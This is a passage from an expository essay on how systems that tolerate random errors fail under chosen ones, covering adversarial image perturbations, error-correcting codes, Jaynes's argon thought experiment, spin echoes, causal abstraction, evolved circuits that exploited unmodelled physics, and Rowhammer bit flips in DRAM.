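A random disturbance is unlikely to line up with the harmful direction by luck. For large *d*, its component along that direction follows a bell curve with standard deviation *e*/√*d*. If *d* is a million and the random disturbance is 100 times larger than the chosen one needs to be, that standard deviation is *h*/10, and reaching *h* takes a ten-standard-deviation event, which has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. Having more harmful directions changes little. Even if all million coordinate axes were harmful, the largest component of a random disturbance would still be only about five times *e*/√*d*.

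Averaging, which protects the steel bar and von Neumann's bundles of wires, also fails when someone chooses the errors. If someone gives a million small errors the same sign, their sum is about 1,000 times larger than when the signs are random.

Image classifiers provided the best-known test of this calculation. A classifier treats a picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value, and divides that space into regions, one for each label. By 2014 researchers had found that tiny, chosen changes to a picture could move it across a boundary between regions, although the same classifiers tolerated random noise well. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gave a first theoretical account of the difference and found the factor √*d* for linear classifiers.

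*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended this result to classifiers with curved boundaries and to opponents with only partial control. Such an opponent looks for the smallest harmful change within a randomly chosen *m*-dimensional subspace of the full *d*-dimensional space. That change has to be about √(*d*/*m*) times as large as the smallest harmful change in the full space. If the opponent controls a random 1% of the dimensions, the change is therefore only about ten times as large, which can still be too small to notice in a picture.

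The formula was tested on four neural networks, with results averaged over 1,000 pictures for each. When *m* was a quarter of *d*, the measured change was within about 1% of the prediction, and when *m* was a hundredth of *d*, it was 4% to 10% above the prediction. For the larger networks, which classified photographs, √*d* is about 400. In one example, one of these networks labels a cauliflower as an artichoke. The random noise that causes this error is plainly visible, and the chosen change that causes it is far smaller.

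The proof requires the boundary to be nearly flat close to the picture, and the requirement gets stricter as *m* shrinks. Fawzi and colleagues could not measure the curvature in the full space, so they drew two-dimensional slices, in which the boundaries looked flat enough for *m* as low as a thousandth of *d*. Their table of measurements only goes down to a hundredth of *d*. The full factor of 400 for purely random noise therefore has less evidence behind it than the intermediate cases do. The theory also gives only a loose estimate of it, since a single random direction may happen to point partly toward the boundary. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) later derived bounds for several other kinds of noise and found that these also predicted the behaviour of deep networks accurately.

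The derivation applies beyond images to any device with many disturbed variables and a fairly flat boundary between working and failing. The opponent must be able to find the harmful direction and push along it; one who can do neither does no more harm than random noise.

### Random and chosen errors in a code

Error-correcting codes allow an exact comparison of random and chosen disturbances, because both can flip the same number of bits and mathematicians have proved limits for both. A code turns a message into a longer string of bits, called a codeword, from which a receiver can recover the message after some of the bits have flipped. The receiver's decoder corresponds to the map *a*. The rate is the number of message bits divided by the number of transmitted bits, so 1,000 transmitted bits at rate 0.5 carry a 500-bit message.

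Shannon's theory, from 1948, treats the flips as random. If each bit flips independently with probability *p*, the highest rate at which errors can be made to vanish in long codes is 1 − H(*p*), where

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 10% the limit is 0.53. A counting argument explains this limit. There are roughly 2⁴⁶⁹ ways to flip 100 bits out of 1,000, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings the receiver might see. That leaves room for about 2⁵³¹ codewords, each with its own set of likely corrupted versions.

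In Hamming's 1950 theory, an opponent chooses which bits to flip. A code survives any 100 flips only if every two codewords differ in more than 200 places. Otherwise the opponent can flip half of the places where two codewords differ and leave the receiver with a string equally close to both. Such a code can be built by adding codewords one at a time and excluding every string within 200 flips of each. Each codeword excludes about 2⁷²² strings, so at least 2²⁷⁸ codewords fit. This is the Gilbert–Varshamov guarantee, a rate of 1 − H(2*p*), or 0.28.

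Nobody knows whether long binary codes can achieve a rate above 0.28 against 10% chosen flips. Alrabiah and Guruswami (2026), in *Binary code rate bounds via classical-quantum channels*, note that this is still the best general lower bound, and they prove the first improvement to the upper bounds in almost five decades. An older upper bound, which theirs strictly improves, is 0.47 at 10%. Chosen flips therefore lower the achievable rate more than random flips do, possibly by nearly half.

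A random code shows why the two limits differ. With 2⁵⁰⁰ random codewords of 1,000 bits, if exactly 100 random bits of one codeword are flipped, the chance that any other codeword lies within 100 flips of the result is below one in a billion. Yet more than 2²⁰⁰ other codewords differ from the original in 200 places or fewer, and the nearest differs in only about 110. An opponent who knows the nearest codeword can confuse the receiver by flipping about 55 of the bits where the two differ. The strings that confuse the receiver exist in both cases, but they make up such a tiny fraction of the space that random flips almost never produce them.

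With 25% of the bits flipped, Shannon's limit for random flips is still a rate of 0.19, but if an opponent chooses the flips and the receiver has to name a single message, the rate tends to zero. *Binary Codes for Error Detection and Correction in a Computationally Bounded World* (Silbak and Wichs, 2025) explains this with an attack. In any code with a positive rate, two randomly chosen codewords have a noticeable chance of differing in at most half of their places. The opponent sees the transmitted codeword, picks a random message, computes its codeword, and flips half of the places where the two differ. When they differ in at most half of their places, this flips at most a quarter of the bits. The receiver then holds a string halfway between the two codewords and cannot tell which one was sent.

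This attack requires almost no computing power. Guruswami and Smith (2010), in *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels*, show that it works even for an opponent who decides separately for each bit whether to leave it alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1.

The loss at 25% happens only if the decoder must give a single answer. If it may return a short list of messages that includes the right one, codes exist that reach 1 − H(*p*) even against chosen flips. Elias and Wozencraft introduced this idea, list decoding, in the late 1950s. The opponent can still move the string to a point between two codewords, but in a good code no point has many codewords near it. According to *Efficient and rate-optimal list-decoding in the presence of minimal feedback* (2025), nobody knows how to do list decoding quickly for binary codes at rates near the limit.

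### Secret randomness and limited computing power

The attacks on codes assume an opponent who knows where the nearest wrong codeword is. Hiding this from the opponent recovers most of the loss, and the easiest way to hide it is for the sender and receiver to share a secret.

Lipton proposed this approach in 1994. The sender and receiver agree in advance on a secret random reordering of the bit positions and a secret random string. The sender encodes the message with a code built for random flips, reorders the bits, and adds the string so that the transmitted bits look like noise. The opponent flips any 10% of them. The receiver removes the string and undoes the reordering, which scatters the flips over positions the opponent could not predict. The decoder then faces 10% random flips, so a rate near 0.53 is possible again.

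A system can stop an opponent from aiming at the harmful direction by rotating its coordinates at random after the opponent has committed to a disturbance. The harmful direction still exists, but a disturbance of size *e* then has a component of only about *e*/√*d* along it, as a random disturbance would, where *d* is the number of dimensions.

Guruswami and Smith showed that the sender and receiver need no shared secret if the opponent must choose which bits to flip without seeing the transmitted bits. The sender draws a private random number *r*, computes a check value from *r* and the message *m*, and encodes all three with a list-decodable code. The receiver decodes to a short list of candidates and keeps the one whose check value matches its *m* and *r*.

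An opponent who knows the code and the message still cannot arrange for a wrong entry to pass the check. In a linear code, the wrong entries differ from the true one by amounts that depend only on the flips, which the opponent chose without knowing *r*. For a message of 6,464 bits, with 64 bits each for *r* and the check value, a given wrong entry passes with probability at most 6 × 10⁻¹⁸. The extra 128 bits reduce the rate by less than 2%. This version needs an impractically slow decoder, but a second, fast version hides Lipton's secret reordering inside the transmitted bits.

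An opponent who reads the whole codeword before choosing the flips can often work out *r*, so the defence has to assume that the opponent's computing power is limited. *Error Correcting Codes that Achieve BSC Capacity* (Shaltiel and Silbak, 2022) constructs codes that reach the rate 1 − H(*p*) and decode to a single answer for every *p* below 25%, against any opponent whose computation stays under a stated polynomial bound in the length of the code. The achievable rate drops from 0.19 to zero at 25% and stays there, because the halfway attack takes so little computation that even a bounded opponent can run it.

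| Who sets the flips | Answer | Best rate at 10% | Best rate just below 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | one message | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Opponent who cannot see the transmitted bits | one message | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Opponent who sees them but has limited computing power | one message | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Opponent with unlimited computing power | short list | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Opponent with unlimited computing power | one message | between 0.28 and 0.47 | close to 0 |

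These rates are possible in principle, but some of the codes behind them have awkward conditions. Shaltiel and Silbak's construction requires the sender and receiver to have more computing time than the opponent, which is an unusual requirement for a defender. Silbak and Wichs's codes run in a fixed time and withstand opponents that use any polynomial amount of time. They need a random string visible to everyone, including the opponent, and a standard assumption that a certain mathematical problem is hard. Close to 25% errors, their rate is 0.037 rather than 0.19, because it depends on the best list decoders that run quickly.

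The opponent in that scheme must also choose the message before seeing the random string. *Binary Codes for Computationally Bounded Errors Under Standard Crypto Assumptions* (Lu, Silbak and Wichs, 2025) removes this restriction, but still requires that fewer than 25% of the bits are flipped. Silbak and Wichs (2025) remove the need for any prior arrangement between sender and receiver in codes over larger alphabets, where each symbol carries more than one bit.

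If an opponent with unlimited computing power has to decide about each bit before seeing the next, the full rate of 1 − H(*p*) is available up to about 8% flips, and a lower rate beyond that, according to the survey in Shaltiel and Silbak's paper. The loss from chosen errors therefore depends on what the opponent sees, when they see it, and how much they can compute. A designer who can control one of these may not have to plan for the full worst case. But the protection is only as good as the secret or the hardness assumption behind it, and many physical systems have neither. Copies of one chip, for example, share a layout, so whoever finds the weak point in one can use it on the rest.

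### Chosen combinations of failures

Redundant systems rely on multiplying probabilities. If three computers do the same job and each has a one in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, the chance that all three fail that day is one in a billion, as long as the failures are independent. But if an opponent can disable one computer with a certain amount of effort, disabling all three takes at most three times as much. Adding a fourth computer makes an accidental loss of all of them 1,000 times less likely, but a deliberate one takes only a third more effort. If the computers are identical, a single flaw may stop them all, and the extra copies add almost nothing to the effort required.

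Engineers also limit failures by dividing a system into modules, so that an error in one does not spread to the others. LibreTexts' *Introduction to Secure Systems* points out that this technique assumes unintentional errors, such as users' mistakes and accidental hardware failures. Someone who breaks in on purpose violates this assumption.

In von Neumann's bundles, the effect of a fixed number of wrong wires can depend greatly on which wires are wrong. The restoring circuit feeds each wire to three majority voters. If 200 wires in a bundle of 20,000 are wrong at random, only about six voters receive two wrong inputs and err, so the output bundle is nearly free of errors.

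An opponent who knows the wiring can choose the 200 wires so that they share voters. The opponent starts with one wire and adds a second that feeds one of the same voters, then a third that shares a different voter with the second, and so on. Each new wire makes one more voter give a wrong output, so 200 wires produce at least 199 wrong outputs, and the circuit removes almost none of the errors. If the opponent can do this at every stage, errors that would otherwise have died out persist. Von Neumann's scrambling of the wires does not prevent this if the opponent can look up how they were scrambled.

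An attacker can sometimes cause a rare fatal failure without knowing how the system is wired. Suppose a machine has 10,000 components, and 50 of the roughly 50 million possible pairs are fatal if both components fail together. If each component has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given day, independently of the others, a fatal pair fails by accident about once in 55 million years. Someone who can make any two components fail on command, undo the failure, and try again needs about a million random attempts on average to hit a fatal pair, which takes about 17 minutes at 1,000 attempts a second.

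## Variables the abstraction leaves out, and searches that find them

A designer's model can describe extra voltage on a wire or flipped bits in a codeword, so the designer can calculate how much of either the system tolerates. The designer cannot do this for a variable that the model omits, because the model cannot describe a change in it.

An abstraction is therefore valid for a particular set of manipulations, and its predictions may fail when someone acts on the system in another way. The physicist Edwin Jaynes illustrated this with a story about argon in which one person makes another believe that a law of physics has failed.

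### Two kinds of argon

Thermodynamics is an abstraction. An experimenter describes a bottle of gas with a few quantities, such as pressure, volume and temperature, and leaves out the position and velocity of each of its perhaps 10²⁴ atoms. Entropy measures how many arrangements of the atoms are compatible with those quantities. By the second law, total entropy does not decrease, so nobody can take heat from surroundings at a single temperature and turn all of it into work with no other effect.

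Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, imagines that argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which are identical except that only A2 dissolves in whifnium, an element that nobody has discovered yet. In his example, a diaphragm divides a box into equal halves, with half a mole of A1 on the left and half a mole of A2 on the right. Both gases are at the same pressure, and a large heat bath keeps them at 300 kelvin, about room temperature.

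An experimenter removes the diaphragm between two gases without knowing that they are different. The gases mix, but the temperature, pressure and energy stay the same. Putting the diaphragm back restores every quantity that can be measured at the time, so the experimenter concludes that the entropy did not change.

Someone who has whifnium can do better. This person puts a whifnium piston beside the diaphragm and then removes the diaphragm. A2 passes through the piston until its pressure is the same on both sides, so it exerts no net force. A1 cannot pass, so it pushes the piston to the right as it expands to fill the box. If the piston moves slowly enough for the temperature to stay constant, the *n*₁ moles of A1 do the work

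*W*₁ = *n*₁*RT* ln(*V*/*V*₁)

where *R* is the gas constant, *T* the temperature, *V* the volume of the box and *V*₁ the volume in which A1 started. This comes to about 860 joules. A piston made of a second imaginary element, whafnium, lets A1 through but blocks A2. It moves to the left and yields another 860 joules. The total, about 1,730 joules, would lift a ten-kilogram weight nearly 18 metres. All of this energy flows in as heat from the bath.

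The first experimenter sees that the argon has the same temperature, pressure and energy as before, and concludes that it has not changed. Yet 1,730 joules of heat have left the bath and become work, lowering the bath's entropy by 5.8 joules per kelvin, which appears to violate the second law. The owner of the pistons knows that the argon began unmixed and ended mixed, which raised its entropy by the same amount. In this accounting, total entropy has not changed, and pushing the pistons slowly back would return the heat to the bath and separate the gases again.

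The two people assign different entropies to the same arrangement of atoms because they group it with different sets of alternatives, and according to Jaynes neither has made an error. The box yields its 1,730 joules only once, while the gases mix, so it is not a source of unlimited energy.

Random motion could in principle produce a real decrease in entropy, but Jaynes explains why nobody sees one. His formula gives odds of about *e* to the power 10¹⁵ against a decrease equivalent to one microcalorie of heat at room temperature. The pistons produce an apparent decrease 400 million times as large every time someone uses them. The first experimenter's description therefore has excellent passive robustness but no robustness against a person with a whifnium piston.

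Jaynes concludes that the second law should be narrowed to the claim that nobody can reproducibly decrease entropy by manipulating the variables chosen to define the state. Anyone who claims more is "at the mercy of a trickster" who controls another variable. The owner of the pistons is vulnerable too, because A2 may itself be a mixture that a third person knows how to separate. Even after the new elements are discovered, the original description still predicts every measurement that does not involve them.

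Jaynes asserts that every physical system has further variables of this kind, but the story does not prove it. Whether a particular system has a usable one depends on its physics. Something similar to the story did happen when the discovery of isotopes, which are chemically almost identical atoms of different mass, confused textbook authors about whether mixing them increases entropy.

### Order that a pulse can recover

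*Spin Echoes* (Hahn, 1950) reports an experiment that shows both how much an omitted variable can matter and where its influence ends. The experiment used atomic nuclei that behave like tiny magnets, such as the hydrogen nuclei in glycerine. In a strong magnetic field, the axis of each nucleus circles around the direction of the field, as the axis of a tilted spinning top circles around the vertical. The frequency is proportional to the field, and was about 30 megahertz in Hahn's apparatus. A short radio pulse tips the nuclei so that they circle in step and together produce a signal in a coil.

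The signal soon fades, mainly because no magnet is perfectly uniform. If the field varies by one part in 10,000 across the sample, the frequencies are spread over 3,000 hertz, and the nuclei end up pointing in all directions within about a third of a millisecond. The coil measures only their total magnetism, so an observer who describes the sample by that total would conclude that its order is gone.

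Hahn then applied a second pulse, and a signal reappeared without a third pulse. If the pulses are *t*₁ apart, this echo peaks 2*t*₁ after the first pulse. In his photographs of glycerine signals, *t*₁ was half a millisecond.

The explanation is simplest for a second pulse that exactly reverses the angles. Take nuclei whose frequency is above the average by an amount Δ, in radians per second. When the second pulse arrives, they are ahead of the average by the angle Δ*t*₁. The pulse changes this lead into a lag of the same size. Because they still circle faster, they make up Δ*t*₁ during the next interval, so at 2*t*₁

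−Δ*t*₁ + Δ*t*₁ = 0

This holds for every value of Δ, so all the nuclei are in step again at the same moment. Hahn's two pulses were identical and did not reverse the angles perfectly. For pulses that tip the nuclei by 90 degrees, each group contributes sin(Δ*t*₁) · sin(Δ(*t* − *t*₁)) to the signal at time *t*, which equals

½ [ cos(Δ(*t* − 2*t*₁)) − cos(Δ*t*) ]

At *t* = 2*t*₁, the first cosine equals 1 and the second cancels out when averaged over many values of Δ. In this idealised case, half of the original signal comes back.

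The experimenter doesn't need to know the angle of any nucleus, since one uniform pulse works for all of them. The echo does require each nucleus to keep precessing at its own rate between the pulses. Hahn describes two ways this fails. Neighbouring particles disturb a nucleus or exchange energy with it, and molecules drift into places where the field is different. The lead a nucleus gains before the second pulse then no longer matches the lag it makes up afterwards.

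According to an EPFL reference page, the echo's strength in simple cases is exp(−2*t*₁/*T*₂) of the initial signal, where *T*₂ is the time constant for disturbances by neighbours. If *T*₂ were 20 milliseconds, an echo would lose 5% of its strength when 2*t*₁ is one millisecond and more than 99% when 2*t*₁ is 100 milliseconds.

Hahn used echoes to measure relaxation times, not to test a theory of abstraction, but his result supports Jaynes's conclusion and adds a limit. Total magnetism is a complete description only for someone who watches the coil without applying a second pulse. After a delay of several *T*₂, the second pulse makes little difference, so an opponent can recover order from an omitted variable only while that variable still holds it.

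### Models that hold for permitted interventions

Researchers on causal modelling include the set of manipulations in the definition of abstraction. A causal model consists of variables and equations that determine each variable from the others and from outside influences. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations with fixed values. For example, unscrewing a light bulb sets the variable "this bulb is lit" to zero, whatever the switch does.

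Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, compare a detailed model with an abstract one. Let *a* be the map from detailed to abstract states, as before, and let *b* be a map from detailed interventions to abstract ones. Write *low*(*i*) for the probability distribution that the detailed model predicts after intervention *i*, and *high*(*j*) for the abstract model's prediction after intervention *j*. The abstract model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every permitted intervention *i*,

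*a*(*low*(*i*)) = *high*(*b*(*i*))

This is the same commuting square, with an explicit list of the interventions for which it must commute. The map *b* must also preserve the order in which interventions build on one another, so that adding a step in the detailed model never conflicts with steps already taken in the abstract one. Rubenstein and colleagues stress that their examples would no longer be exact if they allowed more interventions.

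*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives an example in which a detailed model describes an object near the ground by its mass *m*, speed *v* and height *h*. The abstract model keeps only the object's kinetic energy, ½*mv*², and potential energy, 9.81*mh*. If the only permitted intervention is to set mass, speed and height all at once, the abstract model works, because each such setting determines both energies.

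Now permit someone to change the mass alone. Two objects can have the same energies but different masses, and the same intervention then has different effects on them:

| Object | Mass | Speed | Height | Kinetic energy | Potential energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 kg | 2 m/s | 2 m | 2 J | 19.6 J |
| B | 4 kg | 1 m/s | 0.5 m | 2 J | 19.6 J |
| A, with mass set to 4 kg | 4 kg | 2 m/s | 2 m | 8 J | 78.5 J |
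| B, with mass set to 4 kg | 4 kg | 1 m/s | 0.5 m | 2 J | 19.6 J |

The abstract model cannot distinguish A from B, so no rule stated in terms of the two energies can predict both results. Under Beckers and Halpern's definition, changing the mass corresponds to doing nothing in the abstract model, since any pair of energies is still possible at the new mass. The abstract model therefore predicts no change, which is wrong by a factor of four for A.

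Their example of an election has the same structure. A campaign can show two advertisements to 99 voters in three groups of 33, and the abstract model keeps only each group's total and the winner. This works as long as the advertisements are the only things anyone changes. Buying a single vote is an intervention with no clear counterpart in the abstract model, which does not contain individual voters.

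The list of permitted interventions must be neither too short nor too long. Beckers and Halpern show that if the only permitted intervention is to leave the system alone, and one setting of the outside influences has all the probability, two unrelated models can each count as an exact transformation of the other. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) notes that the definition becomes too weak to be useful when permitted interventions are sparse. Beckers and Halpern also define a strong abstraction, which must cover every intervention the abstract model can express. The energy model does not meet this standard but is still useful. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) removes the list and considers all possible interventions.

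For security, the list of permitted interventions has the same role as the opponent's abilities in a threat model. However, modellers can choose the list to suit the abstraction. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) says that restricting the set serves to retain only the interventions "that can actually be abstracted". An opponent's abilities depend on tools and access, whether or not the model can represent them. A proof that two models agree on the permitted interventions therefore does not show that they agree when an opponent does something else.

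Researchers still disagree about which conditions an abstraction should satisfy. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) describes the debate as resting on intuitions about which models should count as abstractions. It gives an example in which a transformation that satisfies Beckers and Halpern's definition turns a model that correctly describes interventions into one that does not.

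### Searches without hostile intent

A capable optimizer can exploit an omitted variable without wanting to deceive, as the person with the whifnium piston does, or wanting money, as the criminals at the cash machines did. An optimizer here is any process that searches many actions and keeps those that score best, whether a program, an evolving population or a company trying out designs.

When a search scores each action by its result in the physical world, an action that gets a good result through an omitted variable scores just as well as one that gets the same result within the model. The search can find such an action as long as some of the actions it tries affect the omitted variable and the score responds to the effect, even if the searcher doesn't know that the variable exists.

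Passive robustness does not protect against an adaptive search, because each new action depends on which earlier ones worked. Even a random search can find an omitted variable. If one action in 100,000 exploits such a variable, a search that tries 250,000 actions at random has a 92% chance of trying at least one that does. A search that builds on partial successes can find much rarer exploits.

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes such a search. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip of small cells that users can configure as logic gates and connect in different ways. His program could set 1,800 bits that controlled a ten-by-ten-cell corner of the chip. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

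The task was hard because Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal crosses one cell in less than five nanoseconds, while the periods of the tones are about a tenth of a millisecond and one millisecond. A hundred cells had to measure times tens of thousands of times longer than their own delays, and many people told Thompson that this was impossible.

A genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection, began with 50 random configurations. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the difference between the chip's average output voltages for the two tones. In each generation, the best configuration survived unchanged and the other 49 were replaced by offspring of high-scoring configurations, made by exchanging some bits between parents and changing two or three bits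 at random. At five seconds per test, the search took two to three weeks to run 5,000 generations, testing about 250,000 of some 10⁵⁴² possible configurations.

None of the first 50 configurations could do the task. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. Around generation 2,550, the output had waveforms that, Thompson writes, "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 3,500 the circuit appeared to work perfectly, and the last spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson's earlier searches that scored only whether the output was above or below the logic threshold had failed. The search succeeded when the score reflected the small voltage differences that the digital description ignores.

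Thompson then fixed the outputs of cells at 0 or 1, one after another, to find which parts of the chip the circuit was using. He kept each change if performance did not suffer. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered, and some of these had no connected path through which they could influence the output. Fixing the function output of one such cell severely degraded the circuit, even though no other cell used that output. Thompson suggested the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring cells as possible routes, but he did not identify the mechanism.

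The gates in the evolved circuit did not work as logic gates. Designers keep a gate's transistors at two output levels by avoiding certain arrangements, such as uncontrolled feedback loops, but the evolved circuit was full of feedback loops. The score did not depend on whether a circuit followed the designers' rules, so the search used whatever physical behavior the transistors had.

The circuit worked over the range of about ten degrees Celsius that the chip had experienced during the search. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output became unsteady. He also copied the final population to another region of the same chip. The previous best configuration scored about 7% lower there, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Thompson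 worried that the circuit might not work on another chip of the same type, but he did not test this in the experiment. He proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only designs that tolerated the differences would score well.

*The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady alternating signal, without capacitors. A computer could connect ten transistors in many ways through a board of programmable switches. Random networks of transistors hardly ever oscillate, so Layzell also rewarded the strength of the output, even when it was only noise.

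Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that they were not oscillating stably. They had apparently amplified radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, which stayed steady for the two milliseconds of sampling. The tracks of the circuit board served as an aerial, connected through an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. In support of this explanation, Bird and Layzell found that the output voltage of many of these circuits rose when a person's hand came near the board and fell again if the person was earthed.

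Other circuits depended on nearby equipment. Some stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope, because it had been their connection to 0 volts. Some oscillators ran until somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again when the computer reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off, but only if it set the switches in the original order. Exchanging transistors for nominally identical ones shifted an oscillator's frequency by up to 30%. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance expected in the circuit did not oscillate at all, so the researchers could not fully explain how the circuits worked.

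According to Bird and Layzell, a search inside a simulation could not have invented the radio, because whoever writes a simulation decides in advance which influences can reach the circuit. A simulated board would pick up signals from nearby computers only if somebody had included them. A search in simulation therefore cannot exploit unmodelled physics, but its result may not work when someone builds it. A search on real hardware can use anything that affects its score, including the test equipment.

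### Was the abstraction simply false?

The objection that none of this requires a special kind of validity is partly right, but it treats three failures that need different repairs as one. The argument is that if a piston can break the first experimenter's law, the law was false, and if a neighbouring cell can affect a gate, the gate's output never depended on its inputs alone.

Some abstractions fail under the conditions they were built for because they use the wrong variables. Rubenstein and colleagues describe early studies that treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease. Some found that raising it increased the disease, and others found the opposite. On the account the paper uses, one type of cholesterol promotes heart disease and another protects against it, so two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects. The model was meant to predict the effects of changing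 people's diets, but it could not do so reliably without separate variables for the two types.

Other abstractions work until someone uses them outside the conditions they assume. The digital description of Thompson's chip is accurate for circuits that follow the designers' rules, and millions of ordinary circuits depend on it, but his search did not follow those rules. The remedy is to enforce the conditions or extend the model to cover the new use.

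Other abstractions leak, as with side channels, even though all their predictions stay correct. The computers in Layzell's laboratory presumably kept computing correctly while their radio emissions drove a circuit across the room. Fixing this requires a shield or a model that includes the emissions.

| Failure | What happens when someone restores the stated conditions | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
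| Wrong inside its conditions | The prediction still fails | Total cholesterol and heart disease | Change the variables or the rule |
| Pushed outside its conditions | The prediction works again | Logic gates in Thompson's circuit | Enforce the conditions or widen the model |
| Leaking through an omitted variable | The predictions were right all along, and the leak continues | Radio signals from the laboratory's computers | Block the path or add the variable |

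The sceptic's objection is strongest when nobody wrote down the abstraction's conditions, because a defender could then excuse any failure by adding another exception. Jaynes's advice to an experimenter who sees an apparent violation of the second law, which is to search for an unobserved variable, can look like this kind of excuse. But his narrower law would still be false if somebody reproducibly decreased entropy using only the chosen variables.

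The conditions therefore have to be stated before the test, and they have to list what is permitted, because nobody can list everything that is forbidden. Before anyone had heard of whifnium, the first experimenter could have written "using pressure, volume and temperature only", but not "without whifnium". Writing such a list does not ensure that a search will stay within it. Thompson chose his chip because no configuration could damage it, and it ran every configuration the search produced, including those that digital designers must avoid.

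## Digital memory and circuits under deliberate stress

Thompson's search could violate the rules of digital design because nothing on the chip enforced them. Similarly, the bits in ordinary computer memory are safe only if no program opens the same row of cells too many times in quick succession, and for years nothing prevented a program from doing so.

### How a memory cell holds and loses a bit

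The main memory of most computers is DRAM, which stores each bit as electric charge on a tiny capacitor. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) describes how it works. The cells form a grid, and each row shares a wire called the wordline. To open, or activate, a row, the memory raises the voltage on its wordline, and a transistor in each cell then connects the cell's capacitor to an amplifier. The amplifiers read the charges, which drains the cells, and immediately write the values back at full strength. The memory has to close the row before it can open another in the same bank, a block of rows that shares one set of amplifiers.

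Charge also leaks out of the cells on its own, so the computer has to open every row to refresh it before the charge drifts past the noise margin. The DDR3 standard, which covered the memory that Kim and colleagues tested, guarantees that a cell keeps its bit for at least 64 milliseconds without a refresh.

Repeatedly opening a row can also corrupt data in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer that the programmer's model leaves out. Each time a wordline's voltage rises and falls, some cells in the neighbouring rows lose charge a little faster. One opening does no noticeable harm, but the losses add up until the next refresh. If a cell has lost too much charge by then, the amplifiers read the wrong value and write it back at full strength, making the error permanent.

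Kim and colleagues suggested three possible physical causes. The changing voltage on one wordline may partly switch on the transistors of the next row, speed up the flow of charge through unintended conductive paths between cells, or push energetic electrons into neighbouring rows. More than ten years later, engineers still lack a complete account, so designers have to find the limit on row openings by testing. In *Revisiting DRAM Read Disturbance* (2025), Luo, Yüksel and colleagues found that simulations of the physics did not fully agree with measurements on 96 chips of DDR4, the generation after DDR3. They suspect that either the usual method of working out a chip's internal layout fails on modern chips, or the simulations miss a major mechanism. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) also identifies inconsistencies between device-level studies and experiments.

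### Tests on 129 memory modules

Manufacturers had known since the first commercial DRAM chip that cells can disturb one another, and they screened chips for this problem before selling them. Kim and colleagues tested 129 DDR3 modules from three major manufacturers and caused errors in 110 of them. Every module they tested from 2012 or 2013 was vulnerable, and most of the 19 unaffected modules were among the oldest. In the worst module, about one cell in 1,700 could flip.

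The test equipment opened one row about 1.1 million times, once every 55 nanoseconds for a whole refresh period. The first errors appeared after only 139,000 openings in one module, and after 155,000 and 284,000 in two others that the researchers studied closely. At 55 nanoseconds each, 139,000 openings take 7.6 milliseconds, about an eighth of the refresh period.

More frequent refreshing would therefore help, but it would take up much more of the memory's time. In the most vulnerable group of modules, the errors disappeared only when the memory was refreshed every 8.2 milliseconds, 7.8 times as often as the standard requires. Each refresh command took 160 nanoseconds on the test equipment, and the standard requires 8,192 of them every 64 milliseconds. At the faster rate, the memory would spend about 16% of its time refreshing instead of 2%.

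An attacker can flip bits in memory without special equipment. Kim and colleagues wrote a short program that only read from memory and needed no special privileges. It caused between 16,000 and 23,000 bit flips in a 2-gigabyte module on each of three Intel machines, and 59 on an AMD machine. A similar control program read a single address over and over. The memory opened the row containing that address once and served every read from the amplifiers, and no bits flipped. The flips therefore depended on how often the row opened and closed, not on the number of reads. The programmer's model does not include the opening and closing of rows.

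### Ordinary use compared with chosen access

A bank in these modules has 32,768 rows and allows about 1.14 million openings per refresh period. If a program spread those openings at random, each row would get about 35. In the most vulnerable module, it took 139,000 openings of a single row to cause an error, about 4,000 times as many. The probability that random access would open a given row that often is less than one in 10 to the power 400,000. A program that chooses its accesses can reach that count eight times within one refresh period.

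Some programs access the same data constantly. Caches, the small fast memories inside a processor, absorb most of these repeated reads before they reach the DRAM. But as cells get smaller and closer together, fewer openings are needed to flip a bit. *GDDRHammer*, a paper on graphics memory by Hu, Brown and colleagues, lists the lowest reported numbers as about 139,000 for DDR3, 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, a low-power type used in phones. Woo and Saileshwar (2025), in *When Mitigations Backfire*, warn that as the number falls, ordinary applications can also cause flips. The memory would then lose its passive robustness as well.

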